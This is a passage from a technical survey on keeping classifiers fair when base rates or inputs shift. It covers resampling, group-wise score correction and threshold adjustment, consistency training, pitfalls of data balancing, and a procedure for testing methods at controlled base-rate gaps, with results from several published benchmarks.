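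### How well resampling worked

In the main experiments of Roh and colleagues, the test data had half the gap of the training data, and they gave the program the exact value of the test gap. They used logistic regression throughout. The table shows the largest difference between one group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. For models trained for both criteria, it shows either this difference or the corresponding difference for equalized odds, whichever is larger. Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier against a network that is trained to infer the group from the classifier's predictions.

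| Data and criterion | Adversarial debiasing | With resampling | FairBatch | With resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, parity | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| Synthetic, both | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.091 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS, parity | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| COMPAS, both | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.187 | 0.130 |

FairBatch gained the most, and on the synthetic data it did as well as when it trained on the test distribution. Its accuracy rose slightly in all four rows. Resampling did not help adversarial debiasing on COMPAS when the goal was to satisfy both criteria. The increase from 0.111 to 0.117 is small next to standard deviations of nearly 0.04 across five runs, so it is better read as no effect than as harm.

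Preprocessing works better when it matches the gap in the deployment population than when it only shrinks the gap. Reweighing, an older method, balances the training data regardless of the deployment population. The test data still had half the gap, so reweighing overcorrected. After reweighing, adversarial debiasing for parity had a parity difference of 0.087 on the synthetic data and 0.092 on COMPAS, worse than with no preprocessing. Choosing among trained models also works less well than retraining. Shifty, which selects the fairest candidate for a known test distribution, reduced FairBatch's parity difference on the synthetic data from 0.048 to 0.024, compared with 0.003 for resampling.

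The method also helped on real data whose inputs had changed. For models trained on 1990s incomes and tested on 2010s incomes, resampling lowered FairBatch's parity difference from 0.128 to 0.068. It also raised accuracy from 64% to 69%, close to the 70% achieved by training on the newer data.

Roh and colleagues estimated the new gap from 1,000 records and describe using the error range of that estimate as the interval from α to β. The optimisation changes the data as little as possible, so it stops at the end of the interval nearest to the training gap. With 1,000 records, their 90% range would be roughly 0.02 to 0.26. This includes the gap of about 0.2 in Adult, so the program would leave the data unchanged. The improvement suggests that they used a narrower range or the estimate itself. The point estimate is usually the better choice, and the range can be used to check how sensitive the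 result is.

Resampling can help even when the estimated gap is wrong. In one test the true gap was 60% of the training gap, and Roh and colleagues gave the program values from 10% to 70%. On the synthetic data, resampling improved FairBatch's accuracy at every value and its fairness at values above 30%. The fairness results on COMPAS were similar. Errors in the group labels do more damage. When 30% of the training labels for A were flipped at random, FairBatch still had a parity difference of 0.101 after resampling.

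An optional step varies the weights within a cell to keep the inputs closer to the original data. It is hard to recommend because it alters P(X | Y, A), which should stay fixed. It raised FairBatch's parity difference from 0.003 to 0.010, although two other methods improved slightly.

### Correcting scores and moving thresholds

TAP-GPPS, the method that Asiaee and Aryan propose for group-conditional prior probability shift, needs neither retraining nor new target labels. After estimating each group's new base rate from unlabelled data, it applies the correction step of expectation-maximisation once more to every calibrated score p, using the final estimate. In terms of odds, the correction is a multiplication by one factor per group:

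p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b_test/(1 − b_test)] / [b_train/(1 − b_train)]

In the running example, that factor is 3/7 for group 1 and 7/3 for group 0, so scores of 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0 both become 0.5.

The correction is useful even to someone who does not need parity. In the running example, ordinary training produced a classifier that exploited group membership. Correcting its scores and accepting everyone above 0.5 turns it into the equal-error rule, which raises its test accuracy from 72% to 76% and removes its gaps in TPR and FPR.

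To restore demographic parity, the program also chooses new thresholds:

1. Pick an acceptance rate q.
2. In each group, find the threshold that a share q of the unlabelled people exceed. Repeatedly halving the search interval finds it quickly, because raising a threshold never increases the acceptance rate.
3. Estimate the error rate at deployment as Σ_a P(A=a) · [b_a(1 − TPR_a) + (1 − b_a)FPR_a], with TPR and FPR from held-out training data and the new base rates b_a.
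4. Repeat for other values of q and keep the one with the lowest estimated error.

The score correction preserves the order of people within each group. For a given q, the program therefore accepts the same people with or without it, and the correction can matter only through the choice of q. The experiments agree. Asiaee and Aryan changed the base rates of two synthetic groups from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3:

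| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap plus FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| New thresholds on uncorrected scores | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| TAP-GPPS | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Thresholds tuned on labelled test-population data | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 |

Restoring parity lowered accuracy by about two points, and the error-rate gaps grew fivefold. The gap in predictive value between the groups rose from 0.14 to 0.23. The base-rate gap had changed sign but not size, from 0.2 to −0.2, so parity and equalized odds still conflicted. In the running example, the new base-rate gap is zero, and a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores satisfies both criteria.

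On the resampled versions of Adult, where its assumption holds by construction, TAP-GPPS nearly closed the parity gaps reported earlier. The loss of accuracy again depended on the gap between the new base rates. With test base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, the parity gap fell to 0.004 and accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%. With base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, the parity gap fell to 0.013 and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

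### Using the group at the moment of decision

TAP-GPPS needs each person's group at prediction time. Resampling needs the groups only in the training data and in the sample used to estimate the new gap, as long as the fair model does not take A as an input.

This difference can determine whether a method is legal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. TAP-GPPS does almost exactly what the Act forbids. US credit law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex, and for most consumer loans other than mortgages they may not ask for an applicant's race. In the European Union, data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health, but does not put sex or age in the same category. Medicine is more permissive, and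 doctors already use different thresholds by age or sex for some tests.

Anti-discrimination law may therefore give an organisation a reason to seek parity but also prohibit the most direct way of restoring it. If a regulator wants a fair representation to keep vendors from knowing a person's group, separate thresholds also defeat that purpose.

### Consistency training when the inputs have changed

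Changing cell sizes or thresholds cannot make up for kinds of images that are missing from the training data. An, Che and colleagues (2022) use unlabelled deployment data for this in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*. They train on the labelled data with LAFTR or CFair, and use the previous round's model to predict targets for all the data. Where that model is confident, they train the new model to give the same prediction for a transformed version of the input, such as a cropped image. They give more weight to combinations of group and predicted target with fewer confident predictions, because otherwise the groups that the model already handles well would improve most.

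Their experiment with images of coloured shapes tests the two problems separately. When only the association between shape and colour changed, LAFTR by itself stayed accurate and fair without deployment data, as expected from the invariance of equalized odds. When the training data contained only small objects and the deployment data only large ones, LAFTR failed and consistency training helped.

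On face images from a new source, with gender as the target and race as the sensitive attribute, the method reached 86% accuracy with an average equalized odds gap of 5.7 points, compared with 74% and 9.8 points for LAFTR. Consistency training without the balancing reached 84% accuracy but left the gap at 9.3 points. The method depends on transformations that resemble the real change. With only cropping and flipping, its accuracy was 77%. An and colleagues found the transformations limiting for table rows, which have no obvious equivalent of cropping an image.

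### When balancing leaves the dependence in place

The main objection to resampling is that making Y and A independent in the training data need not make a model ignore A. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study joint balancing, which weights each record by P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A). This is the method of Roh and colleagues with a target gap of zero and fixed shares of positives and groups. They balanced data with four causal structures and tested on data without the unwanted associations, using an artificial factor in place of a demographic group:

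| Structure | Task | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and A cause separate features | Digits with coloured noise | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| X causes Y | Helpfulness of reviews | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Another factor is associated with both Y and A | Digits with noise and a green cross | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Y and A jointly determine a feature | Digits, noise colour set by both | 0.67 | 0.00 |

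Balancing worked well in the first case. Without it, accuracy was 0.72 overall and 0.38 for the worst group, and a probe could recover the noise colour almost perfectly from the representation. After balancing, the probe did no better than chance.

In the last row, the noise had one colour if Y, A or both were 1, and another colour if both were 0. Even with four equal cells, the second colour always means Y=0, and two thirds of the images with the first colour have Y=1. The colour therefore still predicts the target, and a model that relies on it misclassifies every image with Y=0 and A=1. Adding a penalty for class-conditional dependence markedly improved accuracy for the worst group. With the green cross, the same penalty lowered that accuracy, probably because the model then relied on the cross alone.

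The test data in these two cases differed from the balanced data in more than the sizes of the cells. The cross was no longer associated with the target, and the noise colour no longer depended on the target, so P(X | Y, A) had changed. Resampling assumes that this distribution stays the same, and it failed in these cases because that assumption did not hold.

When the input causes the target, balancing can create a dependence between the input and the group. Suppose that half of each group has a high income. In group 1, 90% of people with high incomes and 50% of the others repay their loans. In group 0, the shares are 50% and 10%. The base rates are 0.7 and 0.3, as in the running example, and income is independent of group. If a developer balances the data so that half of each group repays, people with high incomes make up about 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. A penalty for marginal dependence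 would then remove information about income, which it would not have done with the original data.

Schrouff and colleagues found this conflict in the reviews experiment. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on balanced reviews were less accurate than models trained on the original ones, and medium penalties made them less stable as the association varied. For this structure, they recommend the marginal penalty without balancing.

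When the causal structure is unknown, Schrouff and colleagues suggest trying several remedies and comparing the results. They predicted blond hair in CelebA, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. Balancing the data raised accuracy for the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall 84%. They first suspected a poor representation, but pre-training on a large image collection barely changed the equalized odds gap. They then trained on the original data with a class-conditional penalty, which should have helped if the problem were a feature that hair colour and gender jointly determine. Instead, accuracy for the worst group fell to 15%, which suggests that some further factor is associated with hair colour. The next step would be to balance the data for other recorded attributes too.

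### When to correct and when to build a new representation

Correction is preferable when the change is mainly in base rates, the developer can estimate it, and every combination of target and group has enough training examples. New thresholds are easy enough to update every month, so they suit an organisation that must maintain parity for a single decision and may use the sensitive attribute A. If the organisation may not use A when it makes the decision, it can resample and retrain instead. An organisation that needs equalized odds and already has a model that satisfies it does not need a correction for fairness, though corrected scores may still improve accuracy.

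Correction should start from the original score or input, because an encoder trained for marginal independence at the old base rates has discarded information about the target. Suppose a vendor in the running example receives only the parity rule's decision for each person. At test time, the rule accepts 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. To restore parity at a 50% acceptance rate, the vendor has to randomly accept some rejected people in group 1 and randomly reject some accepted people in group 0, which gives an accuracy of 71%. Setting new thresholds on the original score also restores parity, but with an accuracy of 76%.

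A new representation is worth the effort when many vendors will use it for purposes that nobody can list in advance, since each purpose has its own target and its own gap. It is also better when the rare cells are nearly empty, so that resampling would repeat the same few people, or when the inputs have changed. In these last two cases the developer also needs new data, such as a representative set or images from the new hospital.

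## Testing and comparing methods under a controlled shift

Ordinary held-out data have the same base-rate gap c as the training data, so they cannot show whether a correction or a new representation will still work after a dependence shift. A developer can change the gap in the held-out data by keeping more people from some combinations of target and group than from others. Testing a model at several gaps shows how it would behave if only the base rates changed.

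### A test procedure

1. Before training anything, split the labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test pool, all with the target Y and the sensitive attribute A recorded.
2. Choose the gaps to test. Include the training gap, zero, the gap expected at deployment and a gap with the opposite sign.
3. For each gap, calculate the share of each cell with the covariance formula used for resampling. Keep the group shares and the overall share of positives fixed.
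4. Train every method on the same training set, with ordinary training as the baseline. Use at least five random seeds, and try equally many settings for each method.
5. Compute overall accuracy, accuracy in each group, the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap at every value of c. Plot them against c, including its sign, and show the spread across seeds.
6. Freeze each encoder and train a probe to predict A from the representation R. Give the four cells equal weight in the probe's training and test data, so that it cannot beat 50% merely by recognising the target.
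7. If other people will reuse R, train several kinds of new classifier on it and repeat step 5 for each.

Suppose the test pool in the running example contains 2,000 people with the training gap of 0.4. Its cells hold 700, 300, 300 and 700 people. Five test sets of 800 people each could look like this:

| c | Group 1, Y=1 | Group 1, Y=0 | Group 0, Y=1 | Group 0, Y=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 280 | 120 | 120 | 280 |
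| 0.2 | 240 | 160 | 160 | 240 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| −0.2 | 160 | 240 | 240 | 160 |
| −0.4 | 120 | 280 | 280 | 120 |

The reversed gap limits the test set to 300/0.35 = 857 people, because 35% of them must come from each of the two small cells.

Drawing a test set of 800 people leaves 1,200 unused. For a fixed classifier, it is better to measure each group's TPR and FPR on the whole pool, since these four rates determine accuracy and both fairness gaps at any value of c. For the equal-error rule at c = 0.4, the 95% interval for the TPR gap is about ±0.06 with the whole pool and ±0.09 with the drawn test set. For measures such as AUC, each person can be weighted by their cell's new share divided by its old share.

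The three rules from earlier sections give these results:

| Rule | Accuracy at c = 0.4, 0, −0.4 | Parity gap at c = 0.4, 0, −0.4 | Gap in TPR and in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80, 0.72, 0.65 | 0.54, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Equal-error rule | 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 | 0.21, 0, 0.21 | 0 |
| Parity rule | 0.71, 0.75, 0.79 | 0, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20 |

The parity rule is the most accurate of the three at the reversed gap because it is more lenient towards group 0, which now has more positives. Testing only a reversed gap would therefore reward overcorrection. The parity gap of ordinary training shrinks as c falls, even though the classifier favours group 1 as much as before, so the plot needs both fairness criteria. If every gap between −0.4 and 0.4 is plausible, the worst accuracies are 0.65 for ordinary training, 0.76 for the equal-error rule and 0.71 for the parity rule.

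The equalized odds gap must be the same at every c, because resampling within cells leaves P(X | Y, A) unchanged. If the gap varies with c, the cells are too small or the code has a bug. For the same reason, this test cannot show whether equalized odds would hold on a new scanner. Testing that requires labelled data from a second place or period.

### Which data may be used to choose settings

A developer can choose settings on the validation set, weighted to the planned gaps in the same way as the test pool, but must not use the test pool itself. A small labelled sample from the deployment population can also help, if one exists and ordinary training is tuned on it too. It is safest to set the selection rule in advance, for example the highest accuracy at c = 0 among models with an equalized odds gap of at most 0.05.

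*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), one of the broadest comparisons of adversarial and generative methods, did not follow this rule. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models and, for each measure separately, reported the setting that did best on the test set. They wanted to give every method its best chance without deciding how to weigh accuracy against fairness, but a row of their results may then combine several models. In one experiment, where a minority group made up only 0.1% of the training images, CFair is listed with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.60 in the two groups and an average error-rate gap of 0.06. No single model can have all three values, because with four equal cells in the test set, the average of the TPR and FPR gaps must be at least as large as the difference in accuracy, which is 0.36.

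Selecting models on validation data can also mislead. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) carefully tuned a baseline with ordinary training on each of seven image datasets. For each other method, they looked for a model that performed better than this baseline in both groups. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, had such a model on all seven validation sets, but the advantage held on only two test sets. FSCL, a contrastive method, had one on six validation sets, and the advantage held on four test sets.

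### Adversaries and disentanglement on coloured digits

Reddy and colleagues trained networks to distinguish even digits from odd ones, with background color (blue or red) as the sensitive attribute. In one training set, 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd digits had a blue background, a correlation of 0.8 in absolute value. In another, the shares were 1% and 99%, a correlation of 0.98. The test set always had equal numbers of each combination of parity and background color. The error-rate gap below is the average of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, and every result is a mean over three seeds.

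| Method | Accuracy at correlation 0, 0.8, 0.98 | Error-rate gap at 0.8, 0.98 | Probe accuracy at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully connected network | 0.95, 0.81, 0.56 | 0.35, 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary, convolutional network | 0.96, 0.88, 0.56 | 0.22, 0.88 | 0.85 |
| LAFTR for equalized odds | 0.96, 0.92, 0.65 | 0.15, 0.69 | 0.98 |
| CFair | 0.94, 0.82, 0.55 | 0.33, 0.89 | 1.00 |
| FFVAE | 0.91, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.97 | 1.00 |

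At 0.8, LAFTR clearly beat ordinary training, CFair roughly matched the fully connected network, and FFVAE did worse than both baselines. At 0.98, every method failed. Reddy and colleagues found FFVAE unstable when they gave more weight to separating the two parts of its code. This is the conflict described earlier, since correctly separated parts are still dependent whenever Y and A are.

A probe could recover the background colour almost perfectly from all three fair representations, and more easily than from the ordinary convolutional network's representation. On the balanced test set, knowing the target does not help predict the colour, so the encoders must have kept information about the colour itself. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the methods' gains come mainly from balancing the groups in the loss and much less from removing group information.

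The parity version of LAFTR supports this reading. It also reached the best accuracy, 0.92, at a correlation of 0.8. If its representation had been marginally independent of colour in the training data, no classifier using it could have exceeded 0.78 on the balanced test set, so the adversary had left a good deal of colour information in the representation.

Removing more information about the sensitive attribute can be harmful. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, made 95% of the training images grey in five of the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 and 5% grey in the other five. On this dataset, called CIFAR-S, adversarial training was less accurate than ordinary training. Because an image's class predicted whether it was grey, the encoder could not remove information about greyness without also making the classes harder to distinguish. A network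 with separate output layers for colour and grey images worked better.

The difficulty of a case depends on more than the strength of the correlation. Reddy and colleagues also placed a small grey box at the top left or top right of each image, with its position correlated at 0.8 with the target. With the box as the sensitive attribute, the fully connected network's error-rate gap was 0.24, compared with 0.35 for background colour. CFair's gap fell from 0.33 to 0.01, while LAFTR's hardly changed. When the box was correlated with the target but the methods were set to remove colour, the fully connected network's accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.86, while its error-rate gap between colours rose only from 0.03 to 0.07. An auditor who checked fairness only by colour could easily have missed the reliance on the box.

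### The ranking changes on census data

On Adult, with age under 30 as the sensitive attribute, CFair did best. The training data had a base-rate gap of about 0.28, but Reddy and colleagues again balanced the four cells of the test set.

| Method | Accuracy | Error-rate gap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| LAFTR for equalized odds | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
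| CFair | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| CFair with the usual cross-entropy loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| FFVAE | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

Part of CFair's accuracy is unrelated to age and comes from balancing the test set, which raised the share of positives from 25% to 50%. That suits CFair, which gives both target values equal weight in training. When Reddy and colleagues chose age bands that were unrelated to income, CFair still scored 0.82, while ordinary training and the cross-entropy version both scored 0.78. This is a good reason to keep the overall share of positives fixed in step 3.

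Both adversarial methods hid age well enough that the probe's accuracy in predicting it was close to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to age being only one of 112 input features, whereas a background fills most of an image. With FFVAE, the probe predicted age almost perfectly from the part of the code that should have contained no age information.

They also combined methods on Adult by adding the fairness term of CFair or LAFTR to FFVAE's objective. Compared with the separate methods, and averaged over several settings, adding CFair's term raised the equalized odds score by 5.98% and accuracy by 1.15%. Adding LAFTR's term raised the equalized odds score by 10.53% but lowered accuracy by 12.66%. In one setting, the combination with LAFTR had perfect fairness scores but an accuracy of 0.49, about what random guessing would achieve. The combination with CFair looks better, but CFair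 alone was more accurate in every setting.

In these results the methods learned only from the biased training set, so the results do not rank the families in general. Null-sampling handled an even stronger association because it also had a representative set, and resampling did well when Roh and colleagues supplied the new gap. A fair comparison has to state what extra data each method received.

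### Recent methods against well-tuned ordinary training

Tan and colleagues compared 13 methods against ordinary training and used more than 10,000 GPU hours for tuning. They found that the optimiser, its learning rate and the pre-trained weights affected fairness considerably, while batch size and network depth mattered less. A benchmark that fixes these choices for all methods may therefore favour the methods that suit them.

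For some of the methods, the table gives the number of datasets, out of seven, on which each method beat tuned ordinary training. RandAugment alters training images at random and was not designed for fairness. FSCL pulls together the representations of people who share a target but belong to different groups. GapReg adds a penalty for disparities between groups.

| Method | Better overall performance | Better equalized odds score | Better performance in both groups |
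|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| FSCL | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| LAFTR | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Resampling | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| GapReg | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Many of the differences are tiny, so the counts are only a rough guide. GapReg shows the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On celebrity photographs, with wavy hair as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, it raised the equalized odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100 and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%. LAFTR hardly differed from ordinary training on most datasets.

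Tan and colleagues recommend trying data augmentation first, on the grounds that it improves parity without loss of accuracy. The claim about accuracy is better supported than the claim about parity. RandAugment is easy to apply and raised performance in both groups on every dataset. However, the gap between the groups widened on five of the seven datasets, so it is a doubtful way to improve parity.

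Six of the seven datasets provide very little evidence about dependence shifts, because Tan and colleagues list different proportions in training and test data only for Waterbirds. The futility theorem of Jones and colleagues predicts that removing group information will not improve performance when the two distributions match, and they found the same in a medical experiment with unbiased training data. On Waterbirds, where the association between bird and background disappears at test, several methods improved both accuracy and fairness. FSCL raised accuracy from 85.6% to 86.8% and the equalized odds score from 66.5 to 90.0. DFR reached 89.8% accuracy and an equalized odds score of 97.8.

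Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without training them on any of these datasets. The models therefore could not learn associations from the biased training sets, though their own training data may contain similar ones. On Waterbirds, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters reached 92.4% accuracy and an equalized odds score of 94.0, far better than tuned ordinary training, but on wavy hair its accuracy was only 68.8%.

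Larger models were not reliably fairer. From the smallest to the largest version, the accuracy gap between groups, averaged over the datasets, rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points for LLaVA-1.6 and fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points for Gemma 3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so developers should repeat the test on the model they are considering.

### Strong associations in photographs

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on training sets with much stronger associations between target and attribute. In its version of CelebA, hair colour matched gender in 90% of cases, and in Waterbirds, the background matched the bird in 95%. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object in the picture were associated with the type of car. The table shows accuracy for the worst combination of target and attribute, averaged over five seeds.

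| Method | Uses group labels? | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Independent (a separate output layer for each group) | Yes | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| BAdd (adds group features during training so that the network need not learn them) | Yes | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| MAVias (finds possible biases with other AI models) | No | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| FLAC | No | 84.3% | 91.1% | 62.6% |
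| EnD (separates people in the same group, joins people with the same target) | Yes | 54.6% | 94.7% | 47.5% |
| GroupDRO (minimises the loss of the worst group) | Yes | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |

The separate output layers that Wang and colleagues favoured in 2020 did well on all three datasets. This approach does not require the network to hide the group. FLAC did well with one association but much worse with two, as expected from a method designed for a single source of bias.

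The comparison by Sarridis and colleagues gives no result for ordinary training, so a reader cannot tell how much any method improved on it. It also includes no adversarial or generative representation methods. Sarridis and colleagues developed three of the methods they compared, BAdd, FLAC and MAVias. They set the weights of FLAC and MAVias separately for each dataset but used the same weights for EnD throughout. GroupDRO's low result also seems to be due to its settings, since a method of this kind did far better on Waterbirds in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues.

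The lack of a baseline is also a problem in tests on face images in new styles. Lin and colleagues tested six methods on styles left out of training, with old age as the target. When gender was the sensitive attribute, accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 82.3%, and the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates ranged from 0.13 to 0.15. When the sensitive attribute was whether a person was Black, accuracy was 69.1% to 74.5% and the sum was 0.15 to 0.18. FDDG, also called FEDORA, had the smallest sum for gender, but the methods were close together.

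Lin and colleagues tested ordinary training in a separate experiment with the same held-out styles and no fairness measures. It predicted old age with 88.0% accuracy, higher than any of the six fairness methods, but its F1 score was only about 26 out of 100. Another method had an accuracy of 88.2% and an F1 score below 4, so it must have labelled hardly anyone elderly. Always answering "not elderly" would apparently be about 88% accurate and would satisfy parity and equalized odds perfectly. When positives are this rare, the plot in step 5 should also show balanced accuracy or F1.

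### Searching for a dataset on which a method fails

The procedure above varies one number. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, instead search for plausible datasets on which a fairness practice stops working. Their program has four stages:

1. It infers a causal graph from a real dataset. The data usually leave the direction of some arrows open, so the program lists every graph that fits.
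2. It estimates the strength of each arrow and draws 1,000 variants of every graph.
3. It generates a new dataset from each variant and discards generated people who are too far from the real ones.
4. It searches for two datasets such that the practice improves fairness on one and worsens it on the other.

They applied this to two methods that adjust a trained model's decisions, using five datasets and three learning algorithms. Threshold Optimizer, which gives each group its own threshold, was robust in 5 of the 15 combinations, and Calibrated Equalized Odds was robust in 2. With logistic regression on Adult, Threshold Optimizer reduced the gap in true positive rates by 0.10 on one generated dataset and increased it by 0.27 on another.

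Deleting the sensitive attribute was no more dependable. When Monjezi and colleagues also changed the overall share of positives, deleting sex from the Adult dataset lowered the gap by 0.26 in one case and raised it by 0.24 in another. The effects of the same practices varied much less on the original datasets, so an ordinary test would have made the practices look safer.

The search is designed to find bad cases, not to estimate how common they are. The competing graphs imply the same independences between variables, so much of the difference between the generated datasets must come from the estimated strengths and the simple formulas fitted to the arrows. In some of the contradictory pairs, the two graphs are identical. The printed definition of the true positive rate is also a problem because it divides by everyone in the group instead of by the group's positives. If the program does the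 same, the measure changes with the base rate even when the classifier treats positives as before.

Monjezi and colleagues did not test any method that learns a representation. Their search could be applied to such a method, and the search would complement a plot against c because it also changes the relations between the inputs.

### Are artificial correlations too easy?

Tan and colleagues object to judging fairness methods on datasets such as Waterbirds. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness there, but few improved both on data about people. They conclude that artificial correlations may be easier to overcome than the differences between real groups, which are subtler and more persistent. Success on such datasets, they argue, may therefore exaggerate how well a method works. Lin and colleagues similarly criticize studies that split one dataset into artificial domains, because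 the split often neither changes the images meaningfully nor creates a strong association between target and group.

The objection is plausible, since gender is harder to separate from a face than a lake is from a bird. But the results of Tan and colleagues do not establish it, because Waterbirds is both their only dataset with an artificial correlation and the only one whose test set removes the correlation. If the other test sets keep the association found in training, a method that stops relying on it can gain little accuracy, however easy the association is to remove.

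One argument for artificial data is that real data rarely come with an unbiased test set. Reddy and colleagues had to cut Adult's test set from 15,060 people to 908 to balance its four cells with the age limit at 30. For a narrow band of older people, only 208 remained, or 52 in each cell, so an error rate near 50% in one cell would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points. They could not reproduce their most extreme digit experiments on Adult. In lending or policing, even a large dataset may lack outcomes for people who were not selected.

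Natural shifts also change several things at once, as with the face images in different styles, while artificial data let a researcher change only the gap.

Neither kind of result predicts the other well. CFair barely improved on ordinary training with coloured backgrounds but was the best method on Adult, so a failure on digits does not rule a method out. The most useful compromise is to keep real faces, X-rays or table rows and change only the cell sizes, as the procedure above does. This keeps group and target as entangled as they are in practice while letting the developer control c. Makar and D'Amour tested their penalties this way on chest X-rays. A second test on data from a different hospital or year, reported separately, can show how much other changes matter.
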